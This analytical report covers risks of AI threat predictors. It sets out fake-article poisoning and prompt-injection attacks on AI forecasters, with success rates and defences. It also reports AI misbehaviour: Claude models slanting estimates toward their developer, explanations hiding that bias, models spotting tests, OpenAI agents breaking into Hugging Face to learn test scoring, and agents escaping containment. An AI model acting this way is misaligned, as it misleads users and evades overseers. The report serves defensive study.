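A predictor can cause harm even if its forecasts don't change events. A list of ways to kill large numbers of people is useful to someone who wants to do it. An adversary who knows where a predictor gets its news can plant a false story there. AI models also forecast the danger of AI, a subject in which their developers have a financial interest.

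### What a list of threats gives an attacker

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be dangerous. A general idea can also show an attacker which approach to pursue, as can drawing attention to something already public. A threat predictor could create all three kinds of hazard. Even if every scenario on its list came from published papers, ranking the scenarios by probability and damage would save an attacker much of the work of choosing one.

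Software designed to avoid harm can also be used to find it. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues took an AI drug-design model that normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, and made it reward toxicity instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the model proposed tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers withheld the operational details. They never made any of the molecules, so the experiment doesn't show that the new ones would work as weapons, but it shows how easily someone could redirect the search. A threat predictor wouldn't need redirecting, because it already looks for the most damaging events.

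Biology has a similar problem. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes models that can increasingly predict results that once required long laboratory experiments. The same predictions could help someone design a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous. The paper's title points to "upstream" reviews of risks and benefits. For a threat predictor, that could mean deciding, before anyone runs it, which subjects it may explore in detail.

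Suppose publishing a scenario multiplies the number of attempted attacks by $m$ and leads to new defences that stop a share $s$ of them. Publication then reduces the risk only if

$$m(1-s) < 1.$$

If publication doubles the number of attempts, the share that the new defences stop, $s$, must be more than half. Defences also take time. A company can often repair a software flaw within days, but a vaccine takes months, and during those months attackers have the information while $s$ is still close to zero.

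| Choice | What an attacker can learn | Who can find mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Which scenarios look most promising | Anyone |
| Publish probabilities and show scenarios only to vetted reviewers | Which broad threats look serious | The reviewers, and anyone who can score the forecasts |
| Withhold everything | Very little, unless the list leaks | The team itself |

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. No outside expert could question the 40,000 weights in the VRYAN model, and a government with a secret predictor would have the same problem. For most threats, a middle choice between secrecy and full publication is probably best. Lu and Zhang (2026) did something similar in *The Corroboration Illusion*, a study of how fake news affects AI forecasters, when they released their code but withheld the fake articles.

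Probabilities can also reveal too much. If the forecast for a very specific kind of attack jumps from 0.1% to 3% in a week with no public news, readers may guess that somebody has found a way to do it. Forecasts for broad categories of attack reveal less. A person should also check the explanation and sources in any AI forecast about weapons before it is published.

### How one fake article changes a forecast

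Most AI forecasters search the news, and almost anybody can publish something that looks like news. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested an attack using 183 questions about stocks and 308 from prediction markets and similar sources. The attacker, who knows only the forecasting question, writes one plausible article about an invented event and publishes it where a news archive will collect it.

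When researchers gave a model a fake article directly, 82% of the stock forecasts that had opposed the attacker's goal switched to the direction the attacker wanted. On the other questions, 74% of opposing forecasts crossed 50%. Some of this is noise, since rerunning the stock forecasts reversed 17% of them. But the fake article changed half or more of the models' decisions, compared with about a fifth for a genuine article in the same position.

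In practice, a forecaster has to find the article first. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions. The rebuilt versions searched so widely that they nearly always found the article.

| System | Politics: found the article | Politics: opposing forecasts reversed | Economics: found the article | Economics: opposing forecasts reversed |
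|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 33% | 31% | 28% | 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 98% | 63% | 89% | 46% |
| Grok system | 97% | 74% | 83% | 57% |

The models could not reliably tell fake news from real news. When asked about each article separately, they flagged 98% of the fakes as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine articles. If one article in a thousand is fake, a flagged article has only about a 0.2% chance of being fake. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor noted the weak sourcing in 29% of the attacked runs, but it was rarely confident enough to override the other agents.

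The damage also did not show up in average accuracy. The stock forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time without the fake article and 52% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. But when the direction the attacker pushed turned out to be wrong, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when it turned out to be right, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. The forecasts mostly followed the attacker, which means a predictor's average accuracy can stay about the same while someone else controls its answers.

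Lu and Zhang got similar results with small open models on 500 ForecastBench questions. One fake article moved 56% of the targeted forecasts from one side of a 50% probability to the other, and ten moved 89%. The attack worked almost equally well whether the fake articles named a major news agency or an obscure website as the publisher. A stricter relevance filter improved accuracy on ordinary news but made the attack slightly more effective. Attackers write their articles to fit the question, so the filter removed more real articles than fake ones.

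Neither study tested forecasts of global catastrophes, which usually start far below 50%. An article that raises a forecast from 0.1% to 5% would not count as a reversal in these experiments, but it could easily set off an alarm. In one of Lu and Zhang's examples, the market gave a 1% chance that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by a certain date, but five fake articles raised the model's forecast from 15% to 85%. This suggests that forecasts of unlikely events can still be manipulated. Long-range forecasts may be harder to move. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, an article that reversed 72% of opposing seven-day forecasts reversed 54% of 30-day ones. An outbreak alarm is therefore probably easier to manipulate than a forecast for 2050.

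A web page can also contain instructions to the model, such as invisible text telling it to report a low risk. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Zhang and Stadie's fake articles contained no such instructions, so their results don't show how well injection works on forecasters. Microsoft and NVIDIA offer filters that can screen retrieved text for instructions, but an ordinary-looking false story contains none for them to detect. If the agent can act, hidden instructions could do more damage than a false story, for example by telling it to send an alert.

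### Why a state might do this

A false report of an outbreak could make a rival close its ports, and a false report about an AI laboratory could make a competitor stop work. After repeated false alarms, officials would also ignore the predictor's warning of a real attack. A government that wanted to hide an outbreak or a weapons programme would instead publish reassuring stories. The most dangerous case might be a third country planting signs of an attack for two nuclear rivals to find. RYAN's officers would have reported such signs without asking who benefited.

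Published triggers make this easier, because the attacker knows how far the forecast has to move. If officials have promised to act at 10% and the forecast is already 7%, the attacker only has to raise it by three percentage points.

An attacker may also want to make a predictor useless. Zhang and Stadie planted pairs of articles with opposite claims, expecting the forecasts to become uncertain, but the forecasts stayed confident and followed whichever article the model gave more weight. The models' explanations mentioned the conflict 83% of the time, but none of the 614 expressed doubt about the direction. Officials who treat a confident number as a sign of good evidence would have no warning that the evidence was contradictory.

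### Manipulated prediction markets

AI forecasters can also pick up false signals from market prices. In 2003, the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that a planned market on political events could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". Many economists have since argued that manipulation doesn't last, because other traders can profit by correcting the price.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested whether bets could distort prices in 817 markets on the website Manifold. They placed bets to move prices by five percentage points, up or down at random, and left some markets alone for comparison. Other traders undid part of the change, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders or if another site had the same question. Markets on catastrophes are likely to be easy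 targets because few people trade in them.

Someone can also manipulate the event that decides a bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studied very short Polymarket contracts on cryptocurrency prices. Traders who had bet on a price bought or sold the cryptocurrency just before the deadline to win their bets. Polymarket then started using a price averaged over time, which sharply reduced the manipulation. Question writers should be equally careful, because if a question about an outbreak depends on one government's case count on one day, that government can choose the answer.

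### Defences against planted signals

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences. In the first, a model removed articles it classified as fake before forecasting. This cut reversals from 74% to 23%, but in a separate test the filter also removed 47% of recent genuine articles. Losing nearly half of the latest news would seriously weaken a system meant to notice new threats.

The second defence splits the news archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and reports the median. If fewer than half of the forecasts are wrong, the median stays within the range of the others. This defence cut reversals from 82% to 14%, but four versions of the same false story, each written from a different angle, raised the rate to 38%. The filter removed only 35% of genuine articles in which the researchers had changed a single fact.

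Using both defences stopped four planted articles, but sixteen altered copies still had some effect. The combination also changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack. Only a team that controls an archive can split it, so a system that searches the open web, as AIRO's models do, can't use this defence without changing how it gets its news.

A better approach is to check where the information came from. Lu and Zhang found that accepting only the 2,000 most common publishers stopped articles from unknown websites, but the attack worked again when they put a trusted publisher's name on the same articles. They recommend evidence of origin that an attacker can't forge, such as digitally signed news feeds. Analysts should also count original sources rather than articles, which Moscow failed to do with RYAN's reports. Hospital records, laboratory tests and satellite images are much harder to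 fake together.

A forecast made without the web is a useful comparison because a newly planted article can't affect it. The Brier score of one of Lu and Zhang's models worsened from 0.159 without news to 0.250 with ordinary news and 0.346 after they planted five articles per question. But small models may be unusually bad at using news, and Alur and colleagues' much stronger system needed web searches to do well on live markets. Forecasts made without the web should therefore be a check on the main forecast, not a replacement for it.

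A large gap between the two forecasts shows that recent news is driving the result, but a real emergency would cause the same gap. The analyst can then use the model's explanation to find the article to check. In Zhang and Stadie's simplest system, 95% of explanations after an attack gave the invented event as the reason for the forecast. The analyst can remove that article and run the forecast again. If the predicted chance of an epidemic falls from 12% to 0.5%, calling the hospital named in the article will be more useful than running more forecasts.

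Taking the median of several models' forecasts protects against a false story that skews only one of them, but it also hides a real warning from a single model. An extreme forecast from one model should therefore prompt a check of its sources, but no larger response.

### Bias in AI forecasts about AI

AI companies train their models in how to discuss risk and have an interest in what the models say. They might prefer a low estimate of AI risk, which makes their products look safe, or a high one, which could support rules that hurt competitors. A model that tends to avoid being replaced could also give a low estimate if a high one would lead its developer to shut it down.

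Comparing models from different developers is the simplest test for bias, but it is inconclusive because nobody knows the true risk. In Kauk's survey of 241 models, those from Chinese developers gave higher estimates of existential risk than American ones. The odds were 1.25 times as high, which would turn an estimate of 10% into about 12%. Different training data could explain this without any commercial bias. Models from the same company can also disagree. AIRO's two Anthropic models differed by at least a factor of three in their estimates of the risk by 2050.

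Changing a detail that should not affect the answer is more informative. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years, with the user mentioning a possible investment in an AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their own developer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google.

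A model might reasonably have taken the question to be partly about the named company. To avoid this problem, a second test had the user quote a tweet that criticised language models and tagged one company, then ask how likely it was that any company would use such models to reach artificial general intelligence. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to the technology when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

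The models' explanations often did not reveal the bias. On the investment question, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said it had affected their answer. In another test, the user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest. A model that treats caution about AI as a good cause might raise a risk estimate in the same way.

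Many of these effects were small, and Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which makes those models look worse than others. But the results are good evidence that a forecaster's preferences can affect its probabilities, and that reading its reasoning is not enough to rule this out.

Neither study tested whether a preference changes estimates of human extinction. Kauk asked about that risk, but used only one wording and recorded only what the models stated. Three further tests would help:

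- **Phrasing:** ask for the chance that humanity survives as well as the chance of extinction, and see whether the answers add up to 100%.
- **Consequences:** tell the model that a high estimate will delay its successor, then tell it that a low one will, and compare the answers.
- **Choices:** ask whether to buy a safeguard that costs $1 billion and would halve a loss of $100 billion. It is worth buying if the risk is above 2%, so a model that states a 10% risk but rejects the safeguard is not acting on its own estimate.

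Nobody appears to have published such a comparison of stated and revealed estimates for existential risk. The tests also have to look like ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might hide a bias if it recognises a test for one.

Forecasts about AI can be wrong without being self-serving. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists a series of forecasts that underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, for example, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. The human forecasters made the same mistake as the models, so commercial bias is an unlikely explanation.

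### Trusting a confident machine

People often rely too much on automated advice, which is known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on the two kinds of error this causes, which are following wrong advice and missing problems that the machine did not flag. A dashboard that shows a 0.01% risk of catastrophe could cause the second error if officials stop looking for dangers themselves. Frequent false alarms can cause the opposite problem, where people stop using a system even when it is right.

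*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that answers from a language model made people more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. This is a serious problem for forecasts of catastrophe, because people have almost no outcomes from which to learn that they were too confident.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance on a machine when its answer is easier to check than to work out alone, but that they can also increase it. A doctor may be able to check an explanation against a scan, but an official can't easily check a page of reasons why the risk of extinction is 6%. A fluent explanation may therefore make the forecast more convincing without making it easier to judge.

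Human reviewers may also miss errors that they share with the model. Spiro reports a correlation of 0.87 between the models' errors and those in human forecasts made before ChatGPT, and concludes that the models have largely learned human biases. Part of this correlation may arise because the models and the humans were forecasting the same outcomes. But if a model and an official both underestimate a new kind of threat, their agreement will wrongly reassure the official.

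Making people decide before they see the machine's answer reduced over-reliance in studies of AI-assisted decisions. An official could write down a probability and a preferred action, then open the forecast and explain any change. This takes only a few minutes, so it is practical even during an outbreak.

There is less evidence on how officials would treat a forecast of catastrophe. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds gaps in existing ways of measuring over-reliance on language models. An agency could measure over-reliance among its staff directly by adding deliberately wrong forecasts to its drills, some too high and some too low, and counting how many they catch.

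## Who controls the predictor and what it may do by itself

Some dangers could develop faster than any government can respond to a warning. A few writers have therefore proposed AI systems that would watch the whole world and stop dangerous acts themselves. Others want a predictor that can only answer questions, so that people still make every decision. Such a predictor would be much safer, but it would still give its owner a large advantage.

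### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance networks around the world and control of a huge number of robots. It would help end disease and scarcity, and would stop anyone from developing technology that could prevent it doing its job. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel called it a nanny because it would protect humanity only while people worked out how to build such an AI safely.

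Goertzel argues that nobody can stop technological progress, that it lets small groups do more and more damage, and that people will become less able to monitor it. He considers a permanent ban on new technology undesirable, so he concludes that humanity needs temporary protection. His argument also assumes that a Nanny is much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that stays friendly. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, suggesting that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the same problems. That seems right, because a system that controls the world's robots could do irreparable harm without becoming more intelligent.

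The safeguards depend on the Nanny's own judgment. Goertzel would give it a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. But the Nanny would have to predict what the majority would think, so the safeguard would fail whenever that prediction was wrong. The Nanny would also resist changes to its goals, including corrections of its designers' mistakes. Goertzel would tell it to stay open to having misunderstood its goals, but concedes that it could misunderstand this instruction too.

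Goertzel calls the idea of an AI Nanny "odious", although he thinks it may be less bad than the alternatives. The developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them, but he hopes an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely. He offers no solution to the objection that if somebody noticed a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny took control, nobody could undo the mistake.

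The handover might not happen on the planned date either. Goertzel suggests relaunching the Nanny for another couple of hundred years if people still haven't solved the problem. A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would block vastly superhuman AI forever.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a more careful argument for watching everybody. It compares inventing to taking balls out of an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

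Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world can't reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

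Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if governments had tried to keep the method secret, other scientists would have rediscovered it. A ban on glass would have left pieces of it everywhere, and the threat of punishment would not have deterred someone prepared to die. He concludes that the only general protection against such a weapon is policing that stops people before they act.

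Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. AI software would interpret the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately. He doesn't estimate today's cost, but calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. At that price, monitoring about 8.25 billion people would cost almost $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks the fall in crime might save more than this.

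### How reliable the policing would have to be

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if it were easy to make. One in a million is about 8,250 people. If the system fails to stop each of them with an independent probability $m$, the chance that it stops them all is

$$(1-m)^{8250}.$$

For a 90% chance of stopping everyone, $m$ can be at most 0.0013%, so the system would have to catch at least 99.9987% of attackers. Civilisation might survive a few failures if each attacker could destroy one city, but it might not survive a single failure if each could start a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom therefore thinks that, in the pandemic case, even one country refusing to monitor its citizens would be unacceptable.

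False alarms would far outnumber correct ones. If 8,250 people worldwide were plotting attacks, a predictor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless people would flag about 8.25 million of them, or 1,000 for each real plotter. Bostrom mentions that governments might lock up anyone whom "unreliable indicators" gave more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few cities had been destroyed. At that ratio, locking up all 8,250 plotters would put 825,000 innocent people in prison.

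These figures depend heavily on how many people would carry out such an attack, and nobody has a good estimate of that for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technological development may not have to continue. If only one person in a billion would do it, there would be about eight potential attackers, and a system with a 99% chance of catching each one would have a 92% chance of stopping them all. Ordinary police work might then be nearly enough.

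Surveillance of citizens also does little about threats from governments. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, a state that watched its own people perfectly could still attack. Bostrom notes that stronger control at home may have made past wars bloodier, because it helped governments collect taxes and conscript soldiers. His remedy for this kind of threat is global governance strong enough to stop states from using the weapon. He adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could in theory provide it.

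### Permanent tyranny and errors at scale

A government could use such a system against anyone who tried to remove it from power. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. By his definition, a stable regime that permanently blocks progress is an existential catastrophe, so a system meant to prevent such catastrophes could cause one.

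Under the earlier condition for harmful pre-emption, a surveillance system that removed 80% of a 10% risk would make the world safer only if its chance of producing a permanent tyranny was below 8%. Nobody can estimate either risk well enough to make this comparison with confidence.

A single predictor would also make the same mistake everywhere. Police forces in different countries have different faults, and people can compare them or move away. If one model judged everyone, a bad update could flag the members of a harmless religious group in every city on the same day, and people could not discover the error by comparing countries.

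Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his paper, he writes almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance and world government because they are already well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He says the case for these measures grows stronger roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

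Bostrom's strongest argument for acting early is that a black ball might leave only days to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build one and leave it mostly switched off, but he accepts that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future leader could turn on. Requiring several independent groups to approve each use would reduce the danger. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

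Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. Governments could track dangerous laboratory equipment, check the backgrounds of people who work with certain germs, and leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. These measures would not protect against every technology that could destroy civilization, but they address engineered pandemics without requiring surveillance of everyone, and governments can reverse them.

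### A predictor that only answers questions

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to get the benefits of a powerful predictor without giving it goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities.

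It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. The system would give each theory $T_i$ a weight according to its simplicity and how well it explains the data $D$. Its answer to a question $X$ would be an average over all of them:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_i P(Y \mid X, T_i)\,P(T_i \mid D),$$

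where $Y$ is a possible answer. In practice, nobody could list every theory, so a neural network would approximate the sum.

Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, and may pick up human goals such as self-preservation from it. Scientist AI would treat most text as evidence about its author. If someone wrote that a virus is harmless, the system would record only that the person wrote it, and would consider whether the statement was true, mistaken or meant to deceive. This should make the system less likely to repeat a planted falsehood, though a lie could still fool it if the simplest explanation for the statement were that it was true.

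Training would never reward the system for what happened after it published a forecast, which removes the incentive that could lead a score-maximising predictor to change events. Bengio and colleagues also think the preference for simple theories would work against hidden agendas, though they say this needs more research. If an agenda takes ten extra bits to describe, the theory that contains it starts with a weight 1,024 times lower.

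### How it would estimate the harm of an action

Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, which is a system that checks another AI's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Suppose an AI agent wants to release a modified microbe to clean up an oil spill. A theory with a 90% weight puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1%, and a rival theory with a 10% weight puts it at 30%. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 3.09\%.$$

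If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the release. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 0.1% and allow it.

The safety rule may be ambiguous, for example if it forbids "serious harm" without defining it. Scientist AI would consider the plausible meanings and could reject an action that was dangerous under only some of them. This caution would also block many harmless actions.

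Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The guardrail would also need to keep a running total of the risk and check whether a series of harmless-looking steps adds up to a dangerous plan.

The latest version of the design compares the harm from giving an answer with the harm from withholding it. If $p_1$ is the probability of harm after answering and $p_0$ the probability after staying silent, the system withholds the answer when

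$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a limit that people set in advance. The comparison is important for warnings. If publishing a forecast would cut the chance of a deadly pandemic from 5% to 1%, the left side is about −1.7, so the system publishes it. A simple rule against any answer followed by a 1% chance of disaster would have suppressed a useful warning.

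### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models. Most of its published work so far is theoretical.

The main result is a mathematical safety argument from July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider all the predictors that training might produce. They call a predictor dangerous if it would cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place. Their central result is

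$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, before training favours any of them. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

They argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured $R$ or $C$ for a working system. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

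The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not people who misuse an honest predictor, honest mistakes, planted instructions or agents built on top of the system. Some of the dangers in earlier cases were of these other kinds. For example, one wrong answer could cause a false warning of a nuclear attack, without any coordinated deception. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues have specified what the step that separates facts from people's statements must do, but they haven't given a complete method for doing it.

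LawZero researchers have also tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a common training technique, so the researchers discuss whether a model could detect that it is in training. If so, tests during training might not show how it would behave afterwards.

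In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt existing language models as guardrails. That could produce something useful sooner, but those models learned by imitating people, which is the problem the full design is supposed to avoid.

### Search, tools and choices

Good forecasting usually requires research, which involves deciding what to search for, which sources to open and when to stop. The AIA Forecaster did far worse on live markets without web searches, so a predictor that could never look anything up would miss many new threats. A system that makes these research decisions to improve its forecasts is already an agent to some degree.

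LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes leaving searches and tools to separate code that people can inspect, with a guardrail that blocks risky answers. This improves on a single model that does everything, because an engineer can limit the code to reading an archive and can record every search. But the predictor and the code together still choose actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, then carrying out the answers.

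When a question has several self-consistent forecasts, the separate code would also have to choose which one to publish, using rules that people wrote. This is better than leaving the choice to a neural network, but it gives whoever writes those rules enormous influence.

Recent events show why a forecasting agent's access to the outside world needs limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes a wider set of incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

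The OpenAI agents had a hacking task, so the incident doesn't show that a forecasting agent would break into anything. But an agent that learns from its forecasting scores could raise them by finding out how evaluators will settle a question, or by influencing the person who settles it. Developers should therefore keep the scoring system on separate computers and test the whole forecasting system as an agent, even if the model inside it only gives probabilities.

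### Who should own a predictor

An accurate forecast is worth more to its owner while nobody else has it. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if an epidemic spreads, and a company's predictor correctly puts the chance of that at 40%. The company expects to make 10 cents on each contract it buys until the price rises. Publishing the forecast would end that opportunity, so the company has a reason to buy first and warn people later. If cases double every week, waiting a week means there are twice as many cases by the time people are warned.

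A state could use the same advantage in war. If its predictor showed that a rival's allies had only a 10% chance of intervening, while everyone else expected 40%, an attack would look much safer. At home, a government could predict protests and arrest the organisers beforehand. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use even an honest predictor to plan how to suppress political opponents.

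| Owner | Trust | Speed | Secrecy | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Low where it could profit from its own warnings | Fast | Strong reasons to hide methods and valuable forecasts | Investors, customers or its home government |
| State | Some at home, little among rivals | Fast if its leaders agree | Can protect dangerous details, but also hide mistakes | The party in power |
| International body | Potentially high if rivals help to run it | Slow if members must agree or supply data | Hard to keep secrets from members | Powerful members and donors |
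| Several competing public predictors | High if users can compare their records | Fast to warn, slower to agree | Low, so forecasts about weapons need vetted reviewers | Lower, unless they share a model or a funder |

Several public predictors are probably the best choice for forecasts and warnings. Suppose there are three, and each has an independent 10% chance of being improperly controlled. If any one can raise an alarm, the chance that someone could suppress every warning is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one could send a false alarm is 27%. If a costly action requires two of the three to agree, the chance that someone controls enough of them to force or block it is about 2.8%.

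This is another reason to let a single predictor trigger only minor steps. The advantage shrinks quickly if all three use the same company's model or depend on the same donor. An international body could receive the warnings and publish the predictors' records without running a predictor itself.

A public-interest predictor can have many kinds of backers, as LawZero does. Donors paid for its launch, and LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, which sells chips to many AI companies. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) names LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation between the two countries. None of this shows that any supporter influences LawZero's research, but a guardrail meant to assess companies' models needs funding and computing power that neither those companies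 nor their suppliers can withdraw.

### Which powers a predictor should have

A predictor's freedom to act should depend on how much harm a mistake would do before somebody could correct it. A DNA supplier's software can hold a suspicious order for a day with little harm, so it doesn't need approval first. Closing a border on the same evidence could separate families and stop medical supplies. People can agree in advance on what would trigger some of these actions, so that they happen quickly without leaving the decision to the predictor.

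Human approval is useful only if the person can refuse, has enough time to decide and, like Petrov, has knowledge from outside the system. If a system sends thousands of alarms a day, people will soon approve its recommendations without reading them.

Restrictions should end automatically unless someone accountable renews them, because whoever gains an emergency power may be reluctant to give it up. But an expiry date cannot reverse a missile strike or the publication of a weapon design, so a predictor should not be able to take either action by itself.

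| Power | Evidence required | Human approval required | Reversibility required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a forecast | A public record on settled questions, with sources and a clear method | None for routine forecasts; a vetted reviewer for anything that could help an attacker | The publisher can correct the forecast, and leaves out details that would be dangerous to release |
| Alert officials | One forecast far above its usual level, with the evidence behind it | None before the alert; a duty officer checks it promptly | Officials can issue an all-clear |
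| Recommend an action | Estimates of the risk with and without the action, and of the harm the action could do | Officials decide, after hearing from independent advisers | The recommendation states what new evidence would change it |
| Release funds | Agreement between independently built predictors, or an observed precursor | Officials approve the trigger, the recipients and a spending limit in advance | The money buys things that are still useful after a false alarm |
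| Restrict people or companies | For a brief hold on one order, a close match to a known danger; for anything wider, independent forecasts and direct evidence | Software may impose the brief hold, but a person reviews it within a day; accountable officials approve wider limits | The limit ends on a fixed date, and those affected can appeal and claim compensation |
| Use force | Direct evidence of an attack from sources outside the predictor; a forecast alone is never enough | Lawful political and military leaders decide, and the predictor has no access to weapons | Leaders first try steps they can reverse, because they cannot undo deaths |
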